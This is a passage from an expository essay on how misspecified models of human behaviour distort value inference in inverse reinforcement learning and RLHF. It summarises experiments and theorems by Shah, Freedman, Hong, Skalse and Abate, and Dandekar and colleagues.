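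The mistake about the boring task would become clear if a short cut to the goal appeared. A model in which the person enjoys the task would predict that they carry on, but they would take the short cut. Steinhardt's counterfactual criterion, which requires good predictions across many possible situations, would therefore rule this model out. Steinhardt and Evans also suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and working hardest on those. Here that means predicting day 100 correctly, though a designer would first need some idea of which day mattered.

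### Bob's cigarettes

Bob has smoked for years and would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the harm to his health, or he may think he would start again anyway. Evans and colleagues had earlier mentioned a daily smoker who regrets smoking and wishes to quit, but Bob need not express any regret. Steinhardt and Evans would still expect an AI assistant not to encourage him to smoke, for example by offering him cigarettes at random moments. They don't regard this as paternalism, which would mean imposing someone else's values on Bob, because Bob himself may not value smoking.

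Perhaps Bob values smoking, or perhaps he doesn't and smokes because he is addicted. Both theories predict that he will smoke with or without the treatment, and in a wide range of other situations. Steinhardt's criterion would accept either theory, so it can't test whether a theory has Bob's values right, even if it tests predictions well. More data on Bob's behaviour would not help the way temperature data would have helped with the drinks. Steinhardt and Evans call this a more profound kind of mis-specification, and say that standard IRL would not find a person's true values even with data from an infinite series of random counterfactual scenarios.

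But Bob's denial and fatalism are beliefs, and in some possible situations he would lose them. If he would then quit, the two theories might make different predictions, and a wide enough set of counterfactuals would include the cases where they differ. In other situations, a clever advertisement would persuade him to smoke more. Somebody has to decide which change of mind is better evidence of what he values, and a criterion that requires only accurate predictions in all these situations doesn't help with that.

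One way to decide what someone values is to rely on choices they make after reflection. People may choose more in line with their true values when they put more effort into a decision. Bob could think about smoking for a month, talk to a doctor, or try living without cigarettes before making up his mind. If his choice then reliably reflected his values, a system could learn them through prediction alone, as long as it predicted this kind of choice.

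This seems to me the most natural response to the example, and it resembles how people already treat each other's considered decisions. Designers still have to choose how much reflection is enough and who gives the advice, and they can't determine either from Bob's behaviour. If Bob never reflects in this way, the system has to predict a choice that nobody has observed. Steinhardt and Evans mention that Christiano and others had made similar proposals, but consider it challenging to turn them into practical algorithms that learn safely.

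A reader of the repost thought the example rested on a confusion, arguing that people dislike some of their own preferences and so come to describe them as not really theirs. The reader accepted that the experience of smoking while wanting not to is real. But on this view Bob prefers to smoke, even if he believes he prefers not to, and this is a problem only if a model assumes that his preferences match his beliefs about them.

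Philosophers also disagree about what valuing is. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) describes a "surface" account, in which valuing something means being disposed to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways. In the rival "layer" account, it means having an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and causes those dispositions. The paper gives the example of Barak, whose depression has taken away almost every sign that he values his relationship, though he sincerely says that he does. The layer account allows that he may be right, and also that Bob may not value the thing he does every day.

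The surface account is closer to the reader's view, but it doesn't reduce values to actions. If Bob is ashamed of smoking and gives it no weight when he thinks about how to live, he may lack too many of the relevant dispositions to count as valuing it. A system that recorded only his purchases would miss this, as would a model tested only on what he does.

One can describe Bob without deciding which of his preferences is the true one. The forum post *What are biases anyway* distinguishes preferences deduced from a person's actions, preferences the person states, and preferences as internal mental judgments. A model could record each separately, which would be more accurate than forcing them into a single reward function. But the assistant would still have to decide whether to offer Bob a cigarette, and it needs a rule for which record to follow when they disagree.

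## How much harm does a wrong model of human behaviour do?

The examples about Alice and Bob show that a wrong behavioural model can lead to wrong conclusions about values, but not how wrong those conclusions will be. Measuring the error requires knowing the true reward function, which nobody knows for a real person. Most researchers have therefore simulated people. They write a reward function and a bias into a program, then check what an observer would infer from its behaviour.

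### Agents in mazes

Shah and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2019. They cite both of Steinhardt's posts for the claim that a wrong assumption about human error can do arbitrarily large damage. Their simulated agents moved around random 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. One agent planned perfectly, two discounted the future hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each of the six also had a version that made random mistakes. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner would collect using the inferred reward function.

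Assuming the agents were optimal gave an average score of 67.0%, and assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7%. Learning the bias from data worked better. One method learned how an agent planned from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then scored 89.5% on mazes with unknown rewards. Another method, which had no known rewards, started from an optimal planner and adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the behaviour. It scored 85.0% when it adjusted them in turn and 86.4% when it adjusted them together.

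These averages hide the fact that, in these mazes, overlooking a systematic bias often did little harm, while overlooking noise could do a great deal. Assuming optimality gave between 83% and 88% for all six agents without noise, including the biased ones, but 8.5% for an agent whose only fault was random noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent that eventually reaches the best square still reveals where that square is, however strange the route.

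Learning also had the drawback of requiring a neural network that could only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with exact planning and a fixed, nearly optimal model of the agent, the score for the perfect planner rose to 98.1%. Scores for the five biased agents without noise were between 87.5% and 98.9%, higher than any of the learning methods achieved. They concluded that designers need a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in known biases.

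Shah and colleagues found that the method that best predicted actions inferred rewards worth only 2.6% of the maximum. This method learned the planner and the rewards together, without starting from an optimal planner. They tested how well each method predicted the perfect planner's actions in new mazes, with the same rewards but different walls. This method was right 72.4% of the time, and no other exceeded 63.6%. Exact planning predicted just 25.7% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good, but its inferred rewards were worth 98.1% of the maximum.

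These results illustrate Steinhardt's argument. The best predictor was almost useless for inferring what the agent wanted, even though moving the walls made the test a mild version of the counterfactual criterion. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains how this can happen, since nothing in the method tied the planner to the rewards. The score was 2.6% for all twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which agent's behaviour the method was given.

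In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) calculated the inferences exactly in small environments, without using a neural network. They found that treating a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted agent may head for a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes it can see both will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

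An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is some evidence that adding known biases to a model can help. But each simulated agent had only one bias, while real people have several.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all of them, so watching it removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about which one it had. A driver that planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed, and watching it removed about half of the uncertainty.

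### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied mistakes about the options a person has. They cite the sequel by Steinhardt and Evans for the point that models of people will probably always be somewhat mis-specified. In their opening example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

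The experiment simulated a person choosing routes across grids with patches of lava. The person picked the best route among the options she had, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and delay. The measure of harm was regret, the true reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong options instead of the right ones. Median regret was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot often made the same plan it would have made with the right options.

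When the best route was among the person's options, the mean regret was 0.04 if the robot assumed too few alternatives and −0.04 if it assumed too many, so the second mistake helped slightly. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must choose the same route from the real set of options and the assumed one, and each pair of sets must be equally likely to occur with the two swapped, because swapping them turns every loss into an equal gain.

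The mistakes did more harm when the best route was in the robot's set of assumed options but wasn't actually available to the person. If the robot's set also contained all the person's real options, the mean regret was 0.23. If it left some of them out (Freedman and colleagues' class B3), the mean was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

A person with only bad options will choose the least bad one. Suppose she has two long routes through lava and takes the slightly better one. If a robot learning her preferences doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly assumes she could have taken several shorter, safer ones, her choice looks like the worst available. The robot then infers that she likes lava and long journeys, when she dislikes both.

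Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of assumed options, which makes this less likely. That can still fail, as in the peanut example. The robot's set includes everything the shopper considered, but she considered only one pack, so her choice still looks like the worst one. Most of the experiments also used randomly chosen sets of options, so they can't show how often people's real oversights cause the extreme cases.

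### Is a small error safe?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024) suggest in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that mis-specification may be manageable if the distortion is also small, but practically insurmountable if a slight error can ruin the inference. Two groups have proved theorems on this question, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

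In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first prove that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. For any behavioural model and any record of continuous actions, such as how far someone turned a steering wheel, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as you like and whose most likely actions are exactly those recorded, but whose reward function differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This person has to differ from the model in just the tiny ranges around the recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues think such an adversarial case is unlikely in practice.

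Their good news is a limit on the average error. If θ* is the true set of reward parameters and θ̃ is the inferred set, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. A better model therefore gives a tighter limit. Since the error on the left is squared, D has to fall by three quarters to halve the limit on the distance itself.

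The result requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. If Maya takes the park rather than the road with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). It is small when someone nearly always makes the same choice, because we then learn that the preference is strong, but not how strong. Raising p from 80% to 99% reduces the curvature from 0.16 to 0.0099, which increases the factor 2/c from 12.5 to about 200.

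Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the model of the human affect the inferred reward, using grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They simulated players with false beliefs about the controls and players who were still learning the game. They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these people and treated it as the true human policy. As the observer's model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

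This is useful evidence from real behaviour, but the task was easy compared with inferring someone's values. In each experiment the observer had to infer just one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

### A loan that behaviour does not reveal

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask when an observer is guaranteed to infer a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. They find that the guarantee holds even if the observer assumes the wrong temperature parameter, β, for a Boltzmann-rational agent. β multiplies Q in the formula for Boltzmann rationality, so an agent with a higher β picks the better action more consistently.

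If the observer assumes β = 1 but Maya's real value is 2, the observer will think the park is worth 1.4 units more than the road when it is really worth 0.7 more. The observer's estimates of her rewards will all be twice as large as they should be, but their order will be right. By contrast, Skalse and Abate prove that a model that assumes she is perfectly optimal is not robust to any mis-specification.

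A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. The discount factor γ is the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 100 on the next step is worth 90 now. The danger comes from potential shaping, a way of changing a reward function without changing behaviour. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number. For a move from state s to state s′, define

R₂ = R₁ + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

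Someone with discount factor γ₁ gains γ₁Φ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later. The later loss is worth γ₁Φ(s′) at the time of entry, so the two cancel and the person behaves identically under R₁ and R₂. Now suppose the observer uses γ₂. The same equation can be written as

R₂ = R₁ + [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets cancels for the observer, but the last term doesn't. Nothing limits the size of Φ, so that term can be as large as you like, however close γ₁ is to γ₂.

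The shaping works like a loan. Suppose Maya's reward function gives her 900 for entering a shop and takes away 1,000 when she leaves on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repayment is worth 900 when she enters, so the loan doesn't affect her behaviour. With a factor of 0.89, the repayment is worth only 890, so each visit appears to earn 10. We can't tell from Maya's walks whether her reward function contains the loan, but a system using 0.89 would plan differently depending on whether it did.

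In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar ranking of policies. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this isn't guaranteed. It uses a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are nearly unrelated and are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

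The same is true of errors about what actions do. Suppose that on slippery ground, a step to the right takes someone straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so behaviour there can't show which reward function the person has. The two functions differ on firm ground, where a step to the right always goes straight and gets a reward of 1 under the first but −1 under the second.

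Another theorem in the paper covers every continuous behavioural model, meaning one where small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is an example. No such model is guaranteed to give even a roughly correct ranking if the observed policy is slightly wrong. In the Boltzmann model, Maya takes the park 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more to her than the road, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so an error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

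This is less serious than it sounds, because Maya barely cares which route she takes. Ruling out tiny reward functions doesn't avoid the theorem, since adding 100 to the reward for each route makes the rewards large without changing her choices. But she would still lose only 0.01 by taking the wrong route. The theorem is more worrying for people whose choices are very noisy, because a preference that matters a lot to them may hardly show in their choices.

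### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence in behaviour grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. Under log-concavity, this also limits the average error in the reward. Skalse and Abate say that any such error can be ruinous. Both results can be true because the two groups make different assumptions and measure different things.

Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward function, so one bad case defeats it, and they acknowledge that this is a worst-case analysis. Hong and colleagues average over the records a person might produce and measure the distance between reward parameters, but this distance can be misleading. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the park are very close but imply opposite preferences, while rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart but both imply that the park is better.

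The most important difference is that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best and treat identifiability as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. Potential shaping, for example, changes the reward function without changing the behaviour it produces. Strong log-concavity also rules out shaping. If two different sets of reward parameters produced the same behaviour, it would make every action more probable midway between them, which is impossible because probabilities must add up to 1.

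So the optimistic theorem applies when designers have already narrowed down the possible reward functions enough to exclude hidden loans. That is easy when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but harder for human values, which include many real cases of enjoying something now and suffering for it later. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true one, or the designers have replaced one mis-specified model with another.

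Even when it applies, the limit can be very loose. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula limits the divergence to about 7.3, but a model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.39. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the formula that small errors in the discount factor are often harmless, at least in simple tasks.

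### What raters believe about the machine

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer. The standard behavioural model assumes that the rater is Boltzmann-rational and chooses between two examples by comparing the total reward in each.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that this leaves out what the rater believes the system can do. For example, raters might compare two clips of a self-driving car, one on a short road along a cliff and the other on a longer road away from the edge. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes may prefer the longer one, even if both want the same thing. A model that omits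 these beliefs could attribute the difference to how much each rater values speed or safety, much as the drinks model in Steinhardt's essay can attribute the effect of the weather to a change in taste.

Dandekar and colleagues used priming to change human raters' beliefs about the system's abilities, and this significantly changed the raters' preferences. In their simulations, training usually worked best when raters' beliefs were close to an ideal based on what the system could achieve after training. Assuming that the system would act perfectly often made the results worse. Suppose a risky move leads to a game worth 1 if the system wins and −1 if it loses, while a safe move is worth 0. A rater who expects perfect play will recommend the risky move. If the trained system wins 40% of the time, following that advice earns −0.2 on average.

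The advice rests on a false belief, so modelling the raters better would not be enough to prevent this loss. Dandekar and colleagues therefore suggest changing what raters believe to match what the system can do. This is easier in training than in ordinary life, because a company can brief its raters before they start, whereas an observer of Maya's walks has to take her beliefs as they are.
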